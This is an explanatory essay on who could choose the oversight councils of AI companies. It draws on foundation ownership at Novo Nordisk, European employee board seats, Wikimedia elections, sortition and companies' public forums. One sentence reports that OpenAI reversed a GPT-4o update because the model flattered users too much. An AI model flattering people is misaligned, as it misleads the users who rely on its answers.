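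Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reported that the change gave the Foundation unprecedented power and that some investors protested. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained, though its 1.79% stake could not have changed the result. Mikael Bak, head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the Foundation should keep its distance from the company and that an independent chair should take over within 18 months.

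He objects that nobody now stands between the Foundation and management. When the company had an independent chair, the Foundation could judge the board's work from outside. Now Sørensen leads both the board, which supervises management, and the Foundation, which would have to replace him if he did that badly. OpenAI has a similar overlap between its boards. Sørensen accepted part of the criticism, saying the Foundation did not want to govern this way in future. He planned to stay for two to three years and find a successor.

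Some shareholders welcomed the intervention. Markus Manns, a portfolio manager at Union Investment, blamed the company for launching Wegovy with too little manufacturing capacity and for underestimating cheaper copies. He thought investors might accept weaker governance for a while if the new board fixed these problems.

In February 2026 the company nominated two experienced drug executives to its board, Jan van de Winkel of the biotechnology company Genmab and Ramona Sequeira, formerly of Takeda and Eli Lilly. In March, Norway's fund again abstained on Sørensen's re-election, citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*).

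The business had begun to recover by the autumn. Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* reports that adjusted operating profit rose 27% in the third quarter of 2026 at constant exchange rates, while sales rose 4%. Unadjusted operating profit fell 9% because the company wrote down the value of an experimental drug and some manufacturing assets. A Wegovy pill brought in 5.4 billion kroner of the quarter's 79 billion in sales. Drugs take years to develop, so the old board oversaw most of the work behind the pill, and the job cuts also began before the new directors arrived. The results are consistent with Sørensen's view that the company needed to move quickly, but they do not prove it.

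The Foundation's decision held, unlike the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The Foundation had a majority of shareholder votes, and it replaced directors while keeping a chief executive whom both sides supported. No group of employees had a reason to threaten to leave for a rival. The Foundation also wanted a faster recovery, as most investors did. A foundation that used the same votes to hold back a profitable product would face much more resistance, even if the legal steps were identical.

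### Do foundation-owned companies plan further ahead?

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to study how such foundations behave in general, which a single boardroom dispute cannot show. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish firms controlled by industrial foundations with about 50,000 other firms from 2003 to 2012. Industrial foundations are nonprofits whose most important aim is to preserve a business. The study adjusts for size, profits and industry, and also compares the foundation-owned firms separately with large firms and with family-owned ones.

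| Foundation-owned firms, compared with | All other firms | Large firms | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Yearly odds of closing or being absorbed | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
| Managers leaving per firm per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
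| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |

The clearest difference is in financial caution. The average firm in the sample financed 42% of its assets with its owners' capital, so a gap of 11 percentage points is large. Companies with more capital and less debt are better able to survive a bad year.

The index of long-term behaviour combines nine accounting measures, such as whether a firm reports research spending, how much cash it holds and whether it cuts staff. Foundation-owned firms scored higher by only about a tenth of the normal spread between firms, and nearly all of that advantage came from more careful finances. There was no clear difference in how they treated employees, and among large firms the foundation-owned ones scored lower on investment. The higher overall score is therefore a weak guide to whether a large foundation-owned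 company would spend more on research or safety.

Foundations are also less patient with managers than the averages suggest. Their firms normally lose fewer managers than comparable firms, but after a year of losses the difference disappears, and they then replace managers more often than family firms do. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a foundation finds it easier to dismiss a manager than a family does to dismiss a relative. Novo Nordisk was still very profitable when its Foundation intervened, but the pattern makes the intervention less surprising.

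Foundation-owned firms also last longer. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30% of them survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms. Part of this gap arises because founders often hand a company to a foundation some 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Among firms that had already reached 30, 80% of the ordinary ones were gone by the age of 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

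Even this comparison does not show that foundations keep companies alive. A founder is more likely to give a company to a foundation if it is already stable and worth preserving, so long-term behaviour may lead to foundation ownership rather than result from it. Thomsen and colleagues say that this selection very probably occurs and that separating it from the effect of foundation ownership would need a different research design. Such a design is hard to find because foundations rarely sell, so researchers can seldom observe the same company with and without a foundation owner.

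Later studies of listed companies have mostly similar findings. Thomsen and Schroeder (2026), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found higher profits and market values at foundation-owned firms, and used the global financial crisis to partly test whether ownership was the cause. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) matched listed firms by size and industry and found that foundation-owned firms had better environmental and social scores, which they maintained during the crisis. Banks also offer foundation-controlled companies better loan terms, according to a summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024), a Columbia Law School site. The same selection problem affects all three findings, since a sound company can get good loan terms whoever owns it.

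The research also has ties to the foundations it studies. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues added that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped pay for the 2018 study under a grant agreement that guaranteed the researchers' freedom. Steen Thomsen also holds a professorship named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to his page at Copenhagen Business School. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and much of the data comes from official records and company accounts, but independent researchers should repeat the work.

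Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits firms that can fund much of their own growth, because a foundation that wants to keep control is reluctant to sell shares to outsiders. The large AI developers depend on outside investors, so from the start their councils face the investor pressure that Danish foundations avoid by growing slowly.

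## Could employees, users or the public elect the council?

Employees have the longest record as voters, because several European countries have for decades required companies to give them board seats. Danish law gives this right to the staff of larger companies, and employees at Novo Nordisk elect four of its nine directors. American law gives the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI no such right. Users elect trustees at the foundation behind Wikipedia. Companies have mostly offered the public consultations of their own design rather than votes.

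### How German employees elect directors

Codetermination is employees' legal right to elect some members of their company's board. A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and often has to approve the largest investments.

In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 staff and half of it in larger ones (Jäger and Schoefer 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). Even with half the seats, employees have less power than shareholders, because the chair, who generally comes from the shareholders' side, breaks ties. The ballot is secret, and all votes count equally. Employees can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five staff. The works council shares decisions on matters such as working hours, monitoring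 and dismissals, but it does not choose the executives.

SAP, the German business software company, has nine supervisory board members elected by shareholders and nine who represent its European employees. The employee representatives include a demand manager and a member of the works council. The most senior of them, Lars Lamadé, works on sponsorships and has been on the board since 2002. They help choose and supervise the chief executive, which no employee representative at a large American AI company can do. But they lose any vote in which all nine shareholder representatives oppose them.

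SAP is not subject to the German codetermination act because it has the legal form of a European company. Instead, a March 2014 agreement with employee representatives gives them half the seats on its supervisory board. Other firms have used the same legal form to keep employees off the board. A company that converts while it is small can generally freeze its existing level of representation and keep it after passing 2,000 staff. *Germany*, an article in the trade publication mind, describes a study by Sebastian Sick, based on data from late 2022, that found many such ways around the law. With good legal advice, an AI start-up with 300 employees could probably avoid German codetermination permanently.

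### The companies founded just before August 1994

Companies with employee directors tend to be larger and older than those without, so simply comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the directors' effect. A German reform allowed economists to make a better comparison. Until 1994 nearly every stock corporation had to give employees a third of its supervisory seats, even if it had only 20 staff. The reform dropped this rule for small companies incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, but those incorporated earlier had to keep their employee directors. The cut-off came from a last-minute deal between political parties, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

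In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared companies incorporated in the two years before the cut-off with those incorporated in the two years after. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, so that they could subtract any difference in pay due only to the firms' ages.

| Outcome | Firms with employee directors, compared with those without | Margin of error |
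|---|---|---|
| Pay, allowing for who works there | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | Includes zero; the main comparison rules out more than 4% |
| Share of income going to labour | About 3 percentage points lower | Includes zero |
| Value added per worker | 2% to 8% higher | More than 20 points either way |
| Buildings, equipment, patents and other fixed assets per worker | Roughly 55% to 80% higher | From about zero to more than double |

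In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that employees with board power would consume the company's assets and scare off investors. The finding that employee directors did not push up wages is strong evidence against this. The investment result is also evidence against it, because it makes a large fall in investment unlikely, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that employee directors raise investment by half.

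Fewer than 7% of the stock corporations founded after the reform reached 500 employees, so these findings come mainly from small firms in which employees held a third of the board seats. They may not apply to an AI developer with thousands of staff who elect half its board.

### Larger firms and other countries

*Employee Board Representation and Capital Investment* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares German firms above and below 2,000 employees, the threshold at which employees' share of board seats rises from a third to half. Growing firms with equal representation responded more strongly to good investment opportunities, although this effect was weaker in risky businesses. Shrinking firms with equal representation were slower to cut back, especially where the work was labour-intensive.

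Employee directors seem less keen on growth when the business is risky, but this caution may not extend to AI safety. The risk in the study was to the company's operations, and therefore to jobs, whereas an AI model can endanger strangers while improving its makers' job security. Employee directors' reluctance to cut back is more worrying, since a council may one day need to close a project on which several hundred of its voters work.

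French employees got board seats in large private companies from 2013, and a 2015 law extended the rule to firms with 1,000 staff in France. Relations between unions and employers are much more hostile in France than in Germany, so the reform was a good test of whether codetermination needs friendly labour relations. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, found that fewer employees left their firms and that firms used fewer fixed-term contracts. Wages generally did not change, and the firms' performance did not suffer. A law on collective dismissals had used the same threshold since 2002, so the researchers compared changes over time instead of relying on the threshold alone.

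French employee directors may have had little influence. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025) found in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* that these directors had limited access to board committees and made no significant difference to performance. Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, so an employee director at an AI company who is not on the safety committee might learn about a worrying test result only after the committee has dealt with it.

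In Finland, firms with at least 150 employees had to offer representation from 1991, but each firm could negotiate its form with the staff, and many chose an advisory role. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, found that labour productivity rose and that firms dismissed fewer workers during the recession that followed. They think better information was the reason. But a Norwegian study, *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, attributes the higher pay at firms with employee directors to the firms' size and unionisation, and finds that the directors made little if any difference to pay.

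Jäger and Schoefer suggest three reasons why the effects are small almost everywhere. Employees usually have a minority of votes, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and unions and labour law deal with many of the problems that employee directors might otherwise raise. The last two reasons apply much less to American AI companies, which have few unions and weaker labour law, so employee directors there could matter more, though nobody has tested this.

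These studies measure wages, jobs and investment, not harm to people outside the company. The closest evidence is about executives' pay. Böckler Impuls (2026), a newsletter from a German foundation with close ties to unions, summarises a study by Jochen Bigus, Aline Grahn and Max Kieslich. In the study, codetermined firms were more likely to tie executives' pay to goals such as job satisfaction and training. In some of the statistical models, they also made less use of stock options that reward high risks. If that result holds up, it matters for safety, because executives with fewer such options gain less from rushing out a product.

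### A second chamber for AI workers

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, wants to give employees much more power than German law does. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (Ferreras, 2025), she proposes that an AI company have two chambers, as many parliaments do. Shareholders would elect one and employees the other. The two would choose top management together, and either could veto the main strategic decisions. No chair could break ties between the chambers, so shareholders could not outvote employees.

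She argues that outsiders cannot write good rules for a technology that changes every few months, and that insiders learn about its problems long before regulators do. Whistleblower protections help only after something has gone wrong and someone has decided to risk a career by reporting it, while employees with a veto could object before the company made its decision. She compares today's companies to a Britain with a House of Lords and no elected House of Commons.

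A mutual veto also has a drawback that she says little about. If the two chambers can't agree on a new chief executive, the company keeps the current one. A veto is best at stopping new actions, so it would work well for blocking a model's release but badly for getting a company that already spends too little on security to spend more.

Harrison Carter proposes a different reform in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Carter, 2026), a note in the *Brooklyn Law Review*. Delaware would create a legal form called the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", with a management board and a separate technical oversight board modelled on the German system. The law would also set mandatory checkpoints in the development of AI systems. Carter considers voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's trust too weak to withstand the commercial pressure on AI companies.

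Carter is right that a legal duty is harder to drop than a promise, but copying Germany's two-board system would not by itself make the upper board independent. In small German stock corporations founded after the 1994 reform, shareholders elect the entire supervisory board. The value of Carter's oversight board would depend mostly on who chose its members. A company could also move its incorporation out of Delaware, as Tesla did in 2024, and so avoid the duty unless other states adopted the same law.

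### Would employees vote for growth?

Employees at AI companies often own a lot of stock, so they are partly investors. This makes Ferreras's case weakest where she presents employees as a counterweight to people who want the highest profit. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed their dismissed chief executive in 2023, they had a lucrative share sale at stake. The Collective Intelligence Project, in *Shared Code*, supports a larger role for employees but warns that they cannot necessarily be relied on to serve the public when a small elite stands to make a great deal of money.

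This problem depends heavily on how many votes each employee share carries. The Collective Intelligence Project admires Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that in 2021 gave its employees shares with ten votes each. If all other shares have one vote, employees need only a little over 9% of the stock for a majority. Suppose staff own 10% of Fernhill, the invented AI company, under this arrangement. They would have 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else, so they could outvote the founders and the cloud company combined.

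If votes follow shares, and 100 senior people in a staff of 1,000 own 80% of the staff's shares, they have 80% of the staff's votes. Under German rules, which give each employee one vote, they would have 10%. Suppose a six-month delay to a new model would lower the share price by 10%. A senior researcher with $5 million in stock would lose $500,000, while a support worker with $50,000 would lose $5,000. One vote per person therefore gives more power to employees who would lose less money if the company delayed a model out of caution. Anthropic's Class E voting share for employees avoids rewarding large shareholdings only if each employee has the same number of votes.

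Giving each employee an equal vote does not remove the financial conflict of interest if even junior staff are rich on paper, as many are at the most successful AI companies. A secret ballot would help somewhat, because nobody could see who had voted against the founders. Employees' knowledge is still valuable, and a few elected seats with full access to information and to the safety committee would let the council use it, but a staff majority would hand control to people with a large stake in growth.

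### Users: the Wikipedia example

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has the best-known board with members chosen by users. Its rules allow up to 16 trustees. Volunteers and affiliated groups, such as national associations of editors, select up to eight, and the board appoints up to seven more. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales has had a seat reserved for him.

In recent elections for the Wikimedia Foundation's board, voters needed at least 300 edits, including 20 in the preceding months. This makes it hard to create fake voters, a problem that token votes have not solved, but it also excludes almost everyone who uses Wikipedia. In the 2021 election, 6,873 people, about a tenth of those eligible, voted to fill four seats. They ranked the candidates, and support beyond what a candidate needed to win passed to voters' next choices.

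The board could remove trustees whom volunteers had elected. In December 2015 it voted eight to two to remove James Heilman, a Canadian doctor elected earlier that year. Heilman voted against his removal, but another trustee elected by volunteers voted for it. The board said it had lost confidence in him. Heilman said he had been pressing for more openness about a plan to develop a search engine with grant money. The foundation's executive director resigned two months later, after a staff revolt partly over the same project. Volunteers elected Heilman again in 2017.

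The voters had no say in his removal and could return him to the board only after a year and a half. A council that can expel its elected members by majority vote can use that power to remove the most critical ones. It would be better to let only the electorate remove them, or to require proof of misconduct.

In 2025 the dispute shifted to who could run. Shortly before voting began, the board removed two shortlisted candidates from the ballot, citing its vetting of candidates. Volunteers protested that the trustees were choosing their own colleagues. Some vetting is necessary, since a trustee with a serious conflict of interest can harm the organization. But a board that can remove candidates without giving detailed public reasons can shape an election. An independent panel could do the vetting and be required to explain its decisions.

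### Would it work for a chatbot?

Wikipedia's voters help make the product, but most chatbot users are customers, so they have less reason to study candidates for an oversight council. There are also vastly more of them. Facebook tried something similar from 2009, letting users vote on changes to its policies and promising to accept the result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed the company's proposals. Facebook had about a billion users, so the threshold was about 300 million votes. The company went ahead with the changes, which included abolishing the votes.

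A 30% turnout threshold was never realistic. A company could make an election binding at any turnout, but a small organised group would then decide for everyone, as in token votes. An AI company could limit voting to people who had used its product for, say, six months, which would keep out most fake accounts but favour enthusiasts.

Enthusiasts may want things that are bad for them or for others. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, whose warm manner many people loved, and restored it for paying users within days after an outcry. Earlier that year the company had reversed an update to the same model because it flattered people too much. Users know better than anyone how a chatbot treats them, and they deserve representation on questions such as privacy and manipulation. But they can't judge better than other people whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the potential victims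 may not be users.

### Directors chosen with the help of a lottery

Choosing council members by lottery, known as sortition, can represent people who do not use the product. The best-known example is the jury. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models will be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify. Keeping such models private would leave a few companies in control, so they looked for other ways to share power, including sortition.

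One proposal is for members of the public to sit directly on an oversight board. People might find it more acceptable for a body chosen by lottery to "elect" board members from a list of nominees, which state governors or other officials could draw up. Two or three board members could also commit to voting as directed by a public poll or a citizens' assembly. Alternatively, a committee chosen by lottery or by stakeholders could run a trust with a "golden share", which can outvote all other shares.

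Letting citizens choose directors rather than serve as directors is sensible. A randomly chosen person may not want to read AI test reports for three years, but can spend a few weekends interviewing candidates and deciding whom to trust. The commitment to follow a poll is harder to fit into American company law, which expects directors to use their own judgement. A company would probably have to write the public's power over a given decision into its certificate of incorporation.

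The list of nominees is again the weak point. A governor whose state collects taxes from an AI company has reasons to nominate people who will not slow the company down. If several unrelated bodies, such as scientific academies, consumer groups and unions, could nominate candidates, it would be harder for one of them to control the outcome.

### How to fill 100 seats by lot

Suppose Fernhill's council gave up its right to choose its successors and asked a body of 100 citizens to elect them. The organisers invite 20,000 randomly chosen adults, and 600 accept. Older people and people with degrees accept more often, so picking the 100 by a simple lottery among the 600 would produce a body unrepresentative of the country.

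In a stratified lottery, the organisers first set how many seats each group gets, in proportion to its share of the population, and then draw names within each group.

| Group | Share of adults | Volunteers | Seats in a plain lottery, on average | Seats in a stratified lottery | A volunteer's chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, under 45 | 15% | 180 | 30 | 15 | 1 in 12 |
| Degree, 45 or over | 20% | 240 | 40 | 20 | 1 in 12 |
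| No degree, under 45 | 30% | 60 | 10 | 30 | 1 in 2 |
| No degree, 45 or over | 35% | 120 | 20 | 35 | About 1 in 3 |

In the plain lottery, people with a degree would get about 70 of the 100 seats, though they are 35% of adults. The stratified lottery reduces this to 35 seats by giving volunteers unequal chances, so a young volunteer without a degree is six times as likely to get a seat as a volunteer with a degree.

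Adding more characteristics soon makes the groups too small. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, more than the number of seats. So organisers instead set a target for each characteristic separately, such as 51 women and 20 people from the north, and a computer searches for sets of 100 volunteers that meet all the targets. The organisers then draw one of those sets at random.

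The method corrects only for characteristics that the organisers measure. If most of the 600 volunteers came forward because AI frightens them, the final 100 will be unusually frightened, even if they match the country by age and education. The organisers can also ask volunteers about their attitude to AI and set a target for it based on a separate survey of the population.

Chance also affects the vote. If 60% of the country would prefer one of two candidates, a random 100 people will give that candidate a majority about 97% of the time. At 55%, this falls to about 82%. A body of 100 is therefore reliable when the public has a clear preference and much less so when it is closely divided, although the choice matters less in a close contest.

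### What a government did with a citizens' assembly

The most ambitious recent test was France's Citizens' Convention on Climate in 2019. Its 150 members were chosen by lottery to match the population on six characteristics, including age, education and region. They met for seven sessions over several months, with help from legal and technical experts, and were paid for their time (Ter-Minassian 2025, *Democratizing AI Governance*). They had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and they produced 149 proposals.

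President Macron had promised to pass the convention's proposals "without a filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct implementation, but the convention had no power to make the government keep that promise. Most of the proposals did not become policy in their original form, and the law that followed in 2021 weakened several of the main ones. Some members felt that the experts were steering them, and activists lobbied them outside the building. Still, the convention showed that ordinary people can handle a technical subject when they have time and help.

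### The companies' own forums

AI companies have also run public forums, with even less authority. Meta has used citizens' assemblies, first in national pilots and later almost worldwide. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for its Claude models and vote on one another's proposals. OpenAI paid outside teams to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI.

None of these exercises bound the company that ran it. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules and compared it with one trained on its own rules, but did not replace the rules for its commercial models. It later added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the exercise, though Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to adopt. OpenAI's programme funded research into methods and gave no group a decision to make.

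Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that companies make the final decision, choose whom to invite and what to ask about, and can leave out whatever would be commercially awkward. A forum on how a chatbot should discuss politics is useful, but its members cannot choose to discuss whether the company should train a larger model. Cohen and Suzor add that seeking consensus can hide dissent.

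They would therefore give the public ways to challenge decisions from outside. Groups need to be able to organise and get independent information, and no single body should hold all the power. These conditions are a useful test for an elected council too. If 100 citizens chose Fernhill's council and then disbanded, nobody would be responsible for noticing if the council stopped doing its job. The same citizens, or a new group drawn each year, could meet again to question the members and decide whether to keep them.

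### Experts or the people affected?

The case for letting experts choose is strongest on technical questions. Ter-Minassian, who favours a mixture, sets out the arguments for the expert side. A majority vote cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, because that depends on evidence. News and entertainment also give people exaggerated hopes and fears about AI. AI changes quickly, while assemblies take months.

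Speed is a good reason not to put every model release to a public vote, but it is a weak argument against electing a council, which a company chooses once a year at most. The argument from evidence is also limited, because tests can estimate how often a model gives dangerous help but cannot determine how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Ter-Minassian cites the Covid lockdowns as a case where expert judgement overrode public opinion. In most democracies, though, elected governments ordered the lockdowns after hearing from experts, which supports expert advice more than expert rule.

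The Collective Intelligence Project makes the opposite case, based on consent. It argues that AI will become part of society's basic infrastructure, and that companies need public trust, which they cannot earn by regulating themselves. It proposes a stakeholder council made up of a changing group of experts and members of the public. The council might have a seat on the company's board, or a contract with the company like the one Meta's Oversight Board has. The Project also proposes juries of specialists to score how severe a model's failures are when the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear.

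It says research shows that codetermination leads companies to invest more, but the German study of small firms supports this only loosely. The case for consent does not depend on such benefits, though, just as people do not usually have to prove that voting raises productivity before they get a vote. According to Isabelle Ferreras' *Worker participation and social democracy in France* (2026), a French government advisory body concluded in June 2026 that economic efficiency alone cannot justify giving employees more board seats, and that the question is also one of democracy.

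Experts could publish an assessment of whether each candidate understands the subject, and a group of affected people chosen by lottery could then elect the council from those who do. The council could still hire its own specialists, as parliaments do. Experts would keep some influence over the outcome, because whoever sets the standard for competence can set it so that only industry insiders pass.

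The Collective Intelligence Project goes beyond elections and argues for shared ownership, which it thinks builds trust, whereas concentrated power distorts incentives and makes the AI industry more fragile. Its main example is the Visa payment network, which began as a cooperative of the banks that used it. No bank would have trusted a card system that belonged to a rival, and joint ownership solved that problem. Competing AI companies could likewise share ownership of expensive infrastructure. But the public would not own such a cooperative, just as the banks' customers did not own Visa. Visa's owners later turned it into an ordinary company with outside investors.
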